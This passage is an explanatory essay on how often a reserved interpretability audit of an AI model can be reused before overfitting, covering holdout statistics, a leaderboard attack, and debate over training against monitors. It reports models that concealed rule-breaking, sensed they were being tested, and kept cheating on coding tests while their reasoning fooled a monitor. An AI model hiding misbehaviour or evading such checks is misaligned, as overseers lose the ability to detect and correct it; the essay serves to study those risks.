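# Adaptive overfitting in repeated interpretability audits: how often a reserved audit can be used

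## What it means to reuse an interpretability audit

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internals, meaning its weights or the numbers it computes as it runs, and ends in a verdict. Most safety tests cover only what a model writes or does. An audit of the internals may catch a model that behaves well under test while its computations show signs of deception. A reserved audit is one that the developer keeps out of training and development and uses only to judge finished models.

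When a model fails an audit, few developers will throw away months of training, so they will usually retrain the model and run the audit again. Call each model submitted to the audit a candidate, and each run of the audit on a candidate, with the result reported to the developer, a consultation. The developer trains a candidate, consults the audit, changes the training after a failure, and submits the next candidate, stopping at the first pass. If the fifth candidate passes, the changes may have removed the flaw, or they may have removed only what this audit detects on its particular prompts. Nobody can tell which from the verdict alone, and each extra round creates more chances for the second outcome. The strictest remedy is to allow only one consultation, but this is contested.

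The statistical field of adaptive data analysis studies the same loop in other kinds of tests, where analysts choose each new question after seeing earlier results from the same data. It quantifies how long they can keep doing this, but those limits apply to only some of the ways an interpretability audit can go wrong.

### What the audit reads, and how developers use it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier. To build one, researchers collect activations from cases with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The probe flags new text when the sum crosses a threshold.

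A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each activation from a few components chosen from a large set. Researchers then look at which texts activate a component and name it accordingly. A named component is called a feature. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods that the AI company Anthropic applied to its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

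Newer tools describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. It does not reward descriptions for being true, but they still became more informative over training. Automated investigators that used them beat the baselines at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

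Developers have begun to describe such tools in their system cards, which report how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, says that the company "experimented with" sparse autoencoder features and two other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May that, during the same pre-deployment checks, natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which the model's activations suggested it believed it was being tested, although its text did not mention this. The researchers also checked these cases with independent methods.

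Two months later, Anthropic relied somewhat more on the tools. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had, on rare occasions, broken a rule and then hidden it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that features associated with concealment were active during those episodes, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. White-box readings of the model's internals also suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral suite. Anthropic judged this rate low enough not to change its overall assessment, citing its many other sources of evidence.

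The same card describes something closer to an audit with a verdict. Before wide internal release, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams spent 24 hours on roughly a dozen quick assessments. In one, they ran a behavioral audit while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Research leadership reviewed a single combined recommendation and then lifted the block on internal use. Anthropic later called the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check". It had missed the most concerning behaviors, which came to light only through monitored internal use.

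In June Anthropic again used the tools for diagnosis, and reported that its interpretability analyses indicated Claude Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. By August the alignment assessment, which draws partly on such analyses, was part of a formal safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses it as one of four supports for the claim that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The other three are experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, and an examination of the training processes actually used.

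On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from the long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks and toward work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason for Anthropic's change was that newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so their outputs and written reasoning reveal less than before. Lindsey wrote that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. In all these uses, interpretability supplied supporting evidence. A reserved audit that could block a release would carry much more weight, so it would matter a great deal whether a pass on the fifth use means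 the same thing as a pass on the first.

### Why a second look differs from the first

A holdout is data that an analyst sets apart from development and uses to check the result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the check works. The predictor is independent of the holdout because the analyst built it without that data, so its accuracy on the holdout is a fair estimate of its general accuracy, with a computable margin of error. In practice, analysts rarely use a holdout only once. After seeing the first result, they change something and test again, and the new predictor is no longer independent of the holdout.

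The statistician David Freedman gave the classic demonstration in 1983. He simulated data with no real relationship between the variables and the outcome. When an analyst keeps only the variables that appear significant and then fits a regression on them using the same data, the regression still shows significant relationships.

An invented example shows how this happens. An analyst starts with 50 variables of pure noise and keeps every one that passes a lenient screen, which noise passes a quarter of the time. About 12 survive by chance. The analyst then tests the survivors on the same rows at the usual 5% level. Each survivor's test statistic is already in the most extreme quarter, and a fifth of that quarter lies beyond the 5% threshold. So roughly one survivor in five looks like a discovery, if dropping the other variables leaves the statistics about the same. On fresh rows the rate falls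 to one in twenty. Both regressions are calculated correctly, but the second gives too many false positives because it tests the variables on the same rows used to select them.

Dwork and colleagues describe the general problem by treating an analysis as a chain of steps, each of which takes in the data and the outputs of earlier steps. Each step may have a guarantee that holds for any earlier outputs fixed in advance. But the actual outputs came from the data, so the data are no longer a fresh sample for the later step, and the guarantee no longer applies.

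An audit can end up in this position even if no one leaks a prompt. Anthropic stated that, apart from its review of behavior during training, none of its alignment assessments of Claude Mythos Preview used the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as training did. A holdout needs that separation. But the company also ran its automated behavioral audit regularly during training, so staff could see the results for one version while they worked on the next. Those results could influence training decisions even if the audit items stayed out of the training data.

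### The audit as a sample and a series of queries

The statistical results apply to an audit once it is described in the right terms. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives such a description for AI agents that rewrite themselves and keep a change when benchmark results favor it. The same set-up fits an audit with little alteration.

The audit runs on *n* fixed items, which are prompts, scenarios or contrast pairs (matched prompts that differ in one respect). The theory treats these items as independent random draws from a much larger population of items of the same kind. When a candidate is run on an item, the detector either fires or does not. The candidate's score is the share of the *n* items on which the detector fires, and its true firing rate is the same share over the whole population. The difference between the two is the sampling error.

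In this picture, each candidate model is a different query to the same sample. Submitting it returns one average, the rate at which the detector fires on that model. The statistician can ignore the model's billions of weights, and how the developer arrived at it matters only insofar as earlier answers influenced it.

Three more symbols complete the notation. The number of consultations is *k*. The tolerated error, ε, is the largest gap between score and true rate that the auditor will accept, and δ is the permitted chance that some consultation exceeds it. What the auditor wants is:

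P( |score − true rate| ≤ ε for every one of the *k* candidates ) ≥ 1 − δ

The number of times a reserved audit can be used is then the largest *k* allowed for a given *n*, ε and δ.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a score of this form, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge grades from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to its behavior. The published score is the share of transcripts graded 6 or higher, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

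Suppose an auditor has 1,000 items and wants to fail every candidate whose true firing rate is 10% or more. A candidate at exactly 10% will set off the detector on 100 items on average, but sampling error makes the count vary from one draw of items to another, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If the auditor put the pass line at 100, such a candidate would pass about half the time. So the auditor leaves a margin and passes only candidates with 84 hits or fewer. Sampling error alone still gives a candidate at 10% a false pass, meaning a pass when it should have failed, about one time in twenty.

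### Three ways reuse produces false passes

A one-in-twenty rate may be tolerable when an audit is consulted once. Sun and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms that make the problem worse when it is consulted several times.

The first is picking the best of several candidates. Suppose the developer submits eight versions of a model, all with a true firing rate of 10%. If their scores vary independently, the lowest will average 86 or 87 hits, well below the 100 expected for each version. A developer who keeps the lowest-scoring version is selecting only for luck on these items, and its score understates its true rate.

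Repeated testing raises the chance of approving a bad model even when nobody compares scores. Suppose 20 bad candidates are tested one after another, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Since the loop stops at the first pass, a developer who fixes nothing but keeps submitting will more likely than not get a model approved within 20 attempts.

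Both of these effects would appear equally if the auditor drew new items for every candidate. A standard correction deals with both by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. Holding the total risk across 20 candidates to 5% means allowing each one 0.25%, which in the running example lowers the pass line from 84 hits to about 73. As a result, some sound candidates will now fail.

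The third mechanism, building later candidates from earlier verdicts, comes from reuse itself and can occur even when no prompt leaks and everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the population of items covers many situations in which a model might deceive, but the 1,000 drawn for the audit happen to include too many sales conversations. The first candidate fails. The developer adds honesty training about medical advice for the second candidate, which also fails. The third gets the same amount of honesty training about sales and passes. The developer reasonably concludes that the sales data made the difference and uses that recipe for the next generation of models. But the third candidate's advantage came partly from the surplus of sales items, so the recipe for those later models was chosen partly because of a sampling accident.

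Dividing the error by the number of tests does not fix this. The correction assumes that someone could have listed the candidates before drawing the items. Here, a different thousand items might have produced different verdicts and so a different fourth model. Sun and colleagues write that the candidates "become functions of the evaluation set". How badly this can mislead depends on how much the developer learns from each consultation. A pass/fail verdict alone reveals far less than a score with item-by-item results.

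All three mechanisms can operate together in an ordinary loop. Sun and colleagues had a small language model propose up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest cover. They reused one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples throughout, then measured every accepted change on 50,000 examples that the loop had not used. Under the worst acceptance rule they compared, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not improvements. The task did not involve reading a model's internals, and 200 rounds is far more than any plausible series of audits on a frontier model, so the figure is not a forecast for audits. It shows that false acceptances can accumulate even when the evaluation set has thousands of examples.

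### Sampling error and detector error

Everything so far concerns the gap between a score and a true firing rate. But nobody audits a model to learn how often a detector fires. The auditor wants to know how often the model deceives, or whatever the property may be, and the firing rate stands in for that. The full error of an audit is therefore a sum:

score − rate of deception = (score − true firing rate) + (true firing rate − rate of deception)

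The first bracket is sampling error. It is roughly proportional to one over the square root of *n*, so using four times as many items roughly halves it. The second bracket does not contain *n*. When it is large enough to turn a fail into a pass, the result is detector error, a wrong verdict that would remain even with unlimited items because the detector does not track the property it is meant to find.

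If a candidate deceives on 10% of items, and a probe fires on 40% of those items and never otherwise, the true firing rate is 4%. With 1,000 items, the probe will fire about 40 times, give or take six. That is far below the pass line of 84, so the candidate will pass almost every time. Using a million items would measure the 4% rate more precisely, but the candidate would still pass.

Holdout theory bounds the first bracket but not the second. In the framework of Sun and colleagues, the guarantee covers the population average of the score. If a detector misreads the model, the theorem still holds, but it describes the average misreading. A limit on *k* derived from such a theorem is the number of times the audit can measure the firing rate reliably. It doesn't guarantee that the firing rate still means what it did before the retraining. Retraining may break the link between the firing rate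 and deception by moving the deception into activations that the probe does not read.

The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrates the difference between the two errors. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 audit sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 scenarios. If the November audit was of similar size, the sampling error on the 43% is about 1 to 1.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain why it is seven points above the next-highest model. More transcripts would not resolve the objections cheema raises. The card's wording and incomplete disclosure leave it unclear how common test awareness is in the transcripts, and the card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behavior.

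Real failures can involve both kinds of problem. One reason Anthropic gave for what its 24-hour review missed was that many of the worst behaviors are rare, so spotting them takes a large number of transcripts. This is sampling error. A behavior that shows up in one item out of a thousand will be absent from a random set of 1,000 items more than a third of the time. Another reason was that the automated auditor struggled to simulate the very long working sessions that most worried the company. Here the detector may have been sound and the sample large, but the items came from the wrong population. Holdout guarantees apply only to the population sampled, so adding more short sessions would not have closed the gap.

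## The case for consulting a reserved audit only once

On the strictest view, a reserved audit gives only one trustworthy result, because the first verdict shapes every later candidate. The people closest to this view argue more broadly that developers should never train a model on the tools meant to catch it misbehaving. None of them proposes a specific number of consultations, but the strictest count almost any response to a detector's findings as a mild form of training on the detector, and a limit of one follows from that.

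### Interpretability as the test set

In machine learning, a test set is data held out of training and saved for the final check. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda describes the hope that interpretability can serve as a test set for alignment. Developers would keep it out of training and use it only to audit the trained model, for example to find out whether the model lies or schemes. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagrees with much of this view but calls it the strongest concern about training on a model's internals.

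In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training a model against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly makes its thoughts better and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", he wrote. Three years later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Researchers may train a model on its output, but never on the method that produced the output or on what their technique for examining that method finds, because they need the technique to learn when the model is misbehaving.

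Mowshowitz was commenting on an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat, such as by making the tests pass without writing working code. A second model read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the researchers penalized the first model when the second found signs of cheating. After a little of this training, the model was more capable and cheated no more than before, but after a lot, it kept cheating while its written reasoning looked harmless. Mowshowitz's explanation is that fooling the monitor earns more reward than behaving well but is harder to discover, so training reaches it later. If that is right, the danger grows with the total pressure a developer applies, and a single penalty may do no harm.

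A developer who consults a reserved audit and then retrains never puts the audit into the training objective, but Mowshowitz argues that this is not enough, because any use of a monitor's information that affects this model or another one applies some pressure. In his view, the indirect pressure is the hard part to avoid. OpenAI's researchers made a similar point about repairing training environments after their monitor flagged a problem. If they fix only the cheating that the monitor can find, they may steer the model toward cheating that it cannot find. They described this pressure as very slight and had not yet found evidence of the effect. The argument is therefore fairly convincing about the direction in which each retraining pushes the model, but it gives little indication of how far.

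Making the audit slow and careful does not help either. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) calls the argument of Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz "100% right". Asked what counts as an interpretability system, Steven Byrnes answered that anything counts if it takes in activations and outputs a number. It could be a probe, or a team of people who study the activations for a week and then score them for scheming from 0 to 10. Once the number helps set the reward, the developer has to ask whether training will undermine the team, just as with the probe.

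Byrnes sees a possible solution in a system more like the human brain, where beliefs and desires would sit in separate parts. An interpretability tool could read the beliefs while the resulting reward changed only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the tool reads. Language models have no such division. Byrnes later added a correction that even the brain-like system would learn to repeat a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm if one turned up by chance.

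The clearest defense of the reserved audit itself came in a comment on Nanda's post. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an April post that favors some training on detectors, quotes the comment and attributes it to Bronson Schoen. Schoen's main concern is keeping a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the chain of thought, which comes earlier in the process that produces the behavior. If the chain of thought is compromised too, the developer can check the internals, which come earlier still. But after training on the internals, the developer has no earlier stage left to check. If the bad behavior then disappears, the model may have improved, or its internals may now hide the problem.

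A commenter on the April post wanted developers to go further and avoid training on anything even remotely similar to the held-out test, and ideally to keep several such tests. The commenter also thought it was better to reserve the chain of thought than the internals, so people who agree on treating something as a test set can still disagree about what to reserve.

### Beating a leaderboard with coin flips

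A mathematical argument also supports consulting a reserved audit only once, and it does not depend on models hiding anything. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions like those on Kaggle, where contestants submit answers, the host compares them with a hidden key, and a public leaderboard shows the scores. The paper describes an attack that moves a contestant with no knowledge of the subject well up the leaderboard.

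The key is a list of *n* yes/no answers. The attacker fills in *k* answer sheets by flipping coins, submits them all, and sees each score. About half the sheets score above 50% by chance. In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the sheets that score below 50%, takes the majority vote of the rest on each question, and submits the result. A slightly stronger version uses every sheet. Reversing every answer on a sheet that is wrong on 52% of the questions makes it right on 52%, so the attacker reverses the low-scoring sheets and takes the majority vote of all *k*.

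It takes two steps to work out how well this does. On a random sheet, the gap between right and wrong answers averages about 0.80√*n* in size, in one direction or the other. Flipping the low sheets turns every gap in the attacker's favor. The chance that any single answer on a sheet is right becomes:

1/2 + 1/√(2π*n*) ≈ 1/2 + 0.40/√*n*

With 400 questions, this is 52%. Now take one question and count the votes. The right answer leads by about 0.80*k*/√*n* votes on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by about √*k*. Measured against that noise, the lead is 0.80√(*k*/*n*). The normal curve turns this into the probability that the majority is right, and when *k* is small compared with *n* the result is close to:

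1/2 + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*) ≈ 1/2 + 0.32√(*k*/*n*)

For *k* = 100 and *n* = 400, the final sheet scores about 65%. The true accuracy of the method is still 50%, because coin flips carry no information about any other question. (The version that throws away half the sheets reaches about 61%.)

Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted toward the leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The final submission had a strongly biased leaderboard score but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places gave no protection, because the attack requires only whether each submission scored above or below half.

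The usual correction for repeated testing fails here because the attacker built the majority sheet from the scores of the other 100. If all 101 sheets had been written before the host chose the key, then with 95% confidence every score would be within about 10 percentage points of the truth. The best of 100 random sheets should score around 56%, well within that margin, but the majority sheet is off by 15 points. More submissions help the attacker far more than they help someone who just picks the luckiest sheet. With 400 sheets, the luckiest would score about 57% and the majority vote about 79%.

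Ordinary engineering can come close to the coin-flip attack without anyone doing anything that looks like cheating, even though every candidate in an interpretability audit has to be a trained model. Suppose a team tries 100 small changes to its training recipe. None of them affects how often the model deceives, but each randomly shifts the detector's readings on the audit items. The team keeps the changes that lowered the detector's firing rate, reverses the ones that raised it, and combines them all in the next candidate. If the effects roughly add up, that candidate will look much better on the audit items but no better on new ones.

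How much this matters depends on *k*. With 1,000 items and five earlier consultations, the formula gives an inflation of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from sampling error alone. That bias could push a borderline candidate over the passing threshold, but it would not make a badly failing candidate look safe. The majority-vote attack is therefore a good reason to limit the number of consultations, but it does little to justify a limit of one.

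An auditor can reduce the problem with methods such as adding noise to the scores, but only up to a limit. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard* (2014), Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved that no efficient method can accurately answer about *n*³ adaptively chosen questions from *n* samples. Thomas Steinke and Ullman soon lowered the limit to about *n*² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. Blum and Hardt cite both papers when they explain why they chose a weaker goal than answering every question accurately.

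These theorems assume, in the attacker's favor, that the auditor has limited computing power and cannot break standard cryptography, and that the attacker knows everything about the population the items came from except which items the auditor drew. The attacker chooses questions whose answers gradually reveal the drawn items, then asks something that is true of those items and false of most others. A developer facing a sealed audit is in a much weaker position and normally isn't trying to defeat it. For an audit with 1,000 items, *n*² is a million consultations. The theorems rule out a method of answering that works forever against anyone, but they don't rule out one that works for many consultations short of a million.

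### Accidents with held-out signals

A developer who plans to consult an audit twenty times, with strict limits on what each result reveals, has to enforce those limits each time. AI companies have already failed to keep a similar commitment, when they trained on chains of thought by mistake after saying that they avoided it.

The nonprofit Redwood Research has written about two of these companies. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it treats the errors as a sign of weak procedures, though it praises Anthropic for reporting them openly. It argues that there are many ways to accidentally put pressure on properties of a model that were supposed to stay held out, that evaluations can then be radically misleading, and that the company may be the last to notice.

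OpenAI accidentally let graders see chains of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. Its score for monitorability, meaning how much an observer can learn from the written reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research accepts this as moderately strong evidence against a huge, easily measured effect, but thinks the results are also compatible with serious damage of other kinds. Once a signal may have been compromised, a developer would expect a steady reading from it whether or not anything went wrong.

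In OpenAI's earlier, deliberate experiment, the researchers could see the damage because they had another way to measure it. Mowshowitz describes a simple task in which cheating was easy to detect. The model trained under pressure from the monitor cheated less than one trained without it, but it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor no longer flagged its cheating. Without an independent count of the cheating, a developer could not have told that this model was misaligned.

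All three cases involved written reasoning, not activations. A chain of thought is text next to the answer, so one badly configured grader can process both. To train on activations, someone has to build a way to extract them and feed the readings into the reward. Nanda thinks this would be a "massive pain" in the highly optimized software that leading companies use for training, and expects nobody to do it soon unless they see a major benefit. A commenter in the same thread estimated the work at a few days at most and was much less reassured. On either estimate, activations seem less likely than text to leak into the training objective by accident.

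Even without any software change, staff who learn why a candidate failed will remember it when they design the next training run. A rule that allows only one consultation, with no retraining for a second attempt, is easy to state and easy for outsiders to check, which may be the best practical argument for it. Schoen, in the comment on Nanda's post, adds a concern about incentives. Companies tend to assume that a useful technique does not cause models to hide things until somebody proves that it does. Schoen considers this burden of proof backward, and would expect a company to keep using a method that appeared to remove cheating even if it had no uncompromised detector left to confirm it.

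### Nanda's reply

The debate that drew in Nanda and Schoen began in February 2026, when Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published *Intentional design*. The piece compares training to "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket" and proposes using interpretability to guide the process as it happens. Critics called this the most forbidden technique. Goodfire's chief scientist replied that he would endorse it for a risky frontier training run only with a strong solution to the problem of separating training from testing, which concedes much of the critics' point.

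Nanda defends research on training with model internals without claiming that companies should adopt it now. Nanda argues that all training pushes a model toward some stand-in for good behavior. Developers already use outputs this way, and Nanda sees no basic reason to forbid doing the same with internals. Whether internals are an acceptable target depends on facts that nobody has yet established. They might even be a better target than outputs for some purposes, such as checking whether a model did the right thing for the right reasons or only because it detected that it was being watched.

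Nanda also doubts that training against a detector must end in concealment. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, tends to take the easiest path. If the model can succeed at its task only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be very robust. But often the model can succeed another way, such as by solving a coding problem honestly with a little more effort, and then defeating the detector only has to be harder than that. This reasonable argument also explains why the outcome may differ from one flaw to the next. A reserved audit has to be most robust when the flaw it looks for helps the model score well in training.

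In the thread, Nanda is less worried about training against a frozen probe, because researchers could probably fit a new probe to the finished model, than about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so and training against each version. One commenter asked why later rounds would be any worse if a refitted probe can still find the model's representation of deception after it has moved once. Nanda answered that each round adds pressure against "the property of being probeable". If Nanda is right, building a new probe after every failed audit is risky. The new probe is statistically fresh, but it belongs to the same family as the old ones, and several rounds of retraining may have made the whole family less useful.

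Participants also disagreed about reinforcement learning, where a probe's score can count toward the reward without the training procedure being able to trace exactly how to change that score. Nanda found this less concerning than training against the probe directly. One commenter guessed that it would be worse, because the model would learn habits that evade many probes at once, whereas direct training would break only the one probe. Nanda replied that developers have long used reward models to score a model's answers. These often work like a probe on the last layer of a network, and they have caused no obvious harm to interpretability. Nanda preferred to find out by experiment how easily a probe breaks. Nobody in the thread could settle the question, but later experiments have tested training against probes directly.

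Goodfire runs its probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training does not alter the activations the probes read. Mowshowitz's *AI 177 Part 2* (2026) calls this "at least better". With enough pressure, though, the model being trained could learn to produce text that misleads the frozen copy and therefore the probe. Goodfire's experiment probably did not apply enough pressure for that to become a serious problem.

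Nanda's strongest objection to the test-set view is that the audit it protects may have little value. In February, Nanda had no trustworthy lie detector and regarded the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards as experimental, with no important decision depending on it. Anthropic has relied on such tools somewhat more since then, but still mainly as supporting evidence. If an audit cannot reliably find deception, protecting it from overfitting preserves very little. Under the strict rule, developers would also be slow to learn how good the audit is, because they would hardly ever use it on models that matter.

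I think only part of Schoen's point about running out of places to look still holds, because "internals" covers many different things. Nanda replied that if linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones may still work, and if all probes fail, there are activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Even a model that has learned to hide one concept may leave others readable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that "held out" is a matter of degree. The degree depends on how often the detector used in training and the detector kept for the audit fail on the same models. Two probes fitted to similar data may fail together almost every time, in which case reserving one of them achieves little.

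### What a developer can do after a failure

If this pressure comes in degrees, the number of consultations matters, and so does what the developer does with a failed result. One participant in the wider debate set out a range of responses, each putting less pressure on the model to hide things than the one before.

The harshest way to use a detector is to add its firing rate to the training objective, so that every update to the model pushes directly against the detector. Tuning is less harsh. The developer leaves the detector out of training, but tries many training recipes and keeps those that make it fire least. A more careful developer would investigate a failure, find its cause, and change that part of the training. At the mildest end, to take a deliberately extreme example, the world stops AI development, destroys the chips, and tries a new approach years later, repeating this until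 the detector does not fire. Even that selects, very weakly, for approaches that the detector cannot read.

By the standard of *The Most Forbidden Technique*, all of these apply some forbidden pressure. The participant who drew up the list accepts this, and sees a race between pressure toward good behavior and pressure toward concealment. The objection to the strict view is that there is no point in building such a detector if nobody may act on what it finds. A developer who can use an audit only once, with no retraining afterward, can still stop a release because of the result, but cannot use the audit to improve the model and then check the improvement. That is a severe restriction for a company that has spent months on a candidate, and the company will be tempted to drop it at the first failure.

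Mowshowitz's position is less strict than the slogan suggests. In the same passage where he forbids training on the technique, he calls the information it provides "precious" and tells developers to use it wisely, so he presumably allows some use of it. The April post is strict only about the most serious findings. If developers catch a model scheming, they should probably not deploy it. Its author is much more willing to retrain a model for sloppy work or cheating on tasks.

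A compromise is to divide the detectors by quality. The participant who listed the responses would build many, train on almost none of them, tune on some, and keep the best for raising the alarm if alignment is failing. Developers would then do most of their trial and error with detectors they can let become unreliable, and would use the reserved audit only on candidates that had already passed the others. That should reduce how often they use it. However, the most accurate detector would not guide development, and a model developed using the weaker ones may learn tricks that also work on the best one. As with any pair of detectors, the plan depends on their failing in different ways, which developers would have to test.

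Investigating the cause of a failure looks like the best response that still permits a second attempt. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests one method, in which a judge model describes the misbehavior at several levels of generality, and the developer derives principles from those descriptions and trains the model on those principles. The hope is that this corrects a whole class of misbehavior, including versions the detector would have missed, whereas a simple penalty would remove only the versions the detector caught.

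To find the cause of a failure, however, the developer usually needs to know which items set off the detector and what the model was doing when they did. That is far more information than a pass/fail verdict, and the leaderboard attack shows how much an analyst can do with less. Pass/fail feedback protects the audit items, but it leaves the developer to guess what went wrong, and a developer who is guessing may try one change after another until a candidate passes. So although pass/fail feedback best limits sampling error, it can encourage the kind of search most likely to produce detector error. One way to avoid this is to discard the failed model and train another, without learning anything about the failure except that it happened.

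## The case for repeated use when failed models are discarded

A developer who discards every failed model and starts over may be able to use the same audit many times without weakening it. Matt MacDermott argued this in March 2025 in the post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes. MacDermott was answering the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only halt AI development or train against the detector. MacDermott thought a halt was implausible and training against the detector was doomed, and proposed starting over with a different model.

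### Drawing again from the list

In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that has the aims its developers intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because a very small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

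Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Training can then satisfy the test by making that small change, so almost every model passes, whether or not it is aligned, and passing is no longer evidence of alignment. The chance that the finished model is aligned stays at about 10%. MacDermott presents this result as likely but not proven, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training.

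Now suppose the developer keeps the test out of training, picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks another idea at random. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 give aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 give misaligned models, and 90 of those pass too. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling: draw at random, throw away whatever fails a condition, and keep the first draw that meets it. The draw that survives has the same distribution as a random member of the group that meets the condition, however long the search took. In MacDermott's example each draw has an 18% chance of passing and an 82% chance of failing, so for the *k*th draw:

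P(first pass on draw *k*) = 0.82^(*k*−1) × 0.18

P(first pass on draw *k*, and the model is aligned) = 0.82^(*k*−1) × 0.09

The second line is half the first for every *k* because the factor for the earlier failures cancels, so a pass on the sixth consultation provides exactly as much evidence as a pass on the first.

This also explains why reusing the audit items does no harm here. The developer could have shuffled the list of ideas before the auditor chose any items, and then worked down it. The verdicts determine how far down the list the developer goes, but they do not change the list.

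MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the phrase. Alice will probably find someone who speaks French. Bob uses the same test, but his candidates can prepare for it, so he will probably pay the first passer-by with a phone.

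On average the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, draws to get a pass, and about one developer in seven will still have no pass after ten. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, describes hypothetical training runs that cost $10 billion each and suggests that an organization would be unlikely to discard more than several. At that price, the average developer in the example would discard about $46 billion of training before getting a model with an even chance of being aligned.

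### What a limit on attempts changes

The constant 50% is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which 20 bad candidates, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, had a 64% chance of producing at least one. That calculation assumed every candidate was bad, whereas the 50% is the share of passes that are correct when one candidate in ten is good. More attempts make false and true passes more likely in the same proportion, so this share stays constant.

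In MacDermott's example, a released model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned regardless of how many attempts the developer allows, but allowing more attempts raises the chance of releasing a misaligned model. If the developer allows one attempt and releases nothing when it fails, the chance of releasing an aligned model is 9%, a misaligned model 9%, and nothing 82%. With up to five attempts, the chances are about 31%, 31% and 37%. With no limit, they are 50%, 50% and zero.

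So a rule of one consultation reduces the risk of releasing a misaligned model from 50% to 9%, but only because it usually prevents any release. It doesn't make a pass more believable. If the company would release its failed model anyway, the rule would do more harm than good, because only about 1% of the failed models in this example are aligned. The rule is therefore valuable to a company that is really prepared to release nothing.

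### When the ideas share a fate

MacDermott's calculation assumes each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* calls this kind of assumption very unrealistic. Successive training runs at one company may differ only in a few settings. Even very different ideas come from people who talk to each other and share an understanding of the problem, and whether any of them works depends on how hard alignment is. If the test is any good, every failure should lower the developer's estimate of how many ideas work.

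This effect can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer thinks alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that half of the ideas work, or very hard, so that only 1% do. With the same test as before, a passing model is aligned 90% of the time in the easy world but only about 8% of the time in the hard world.

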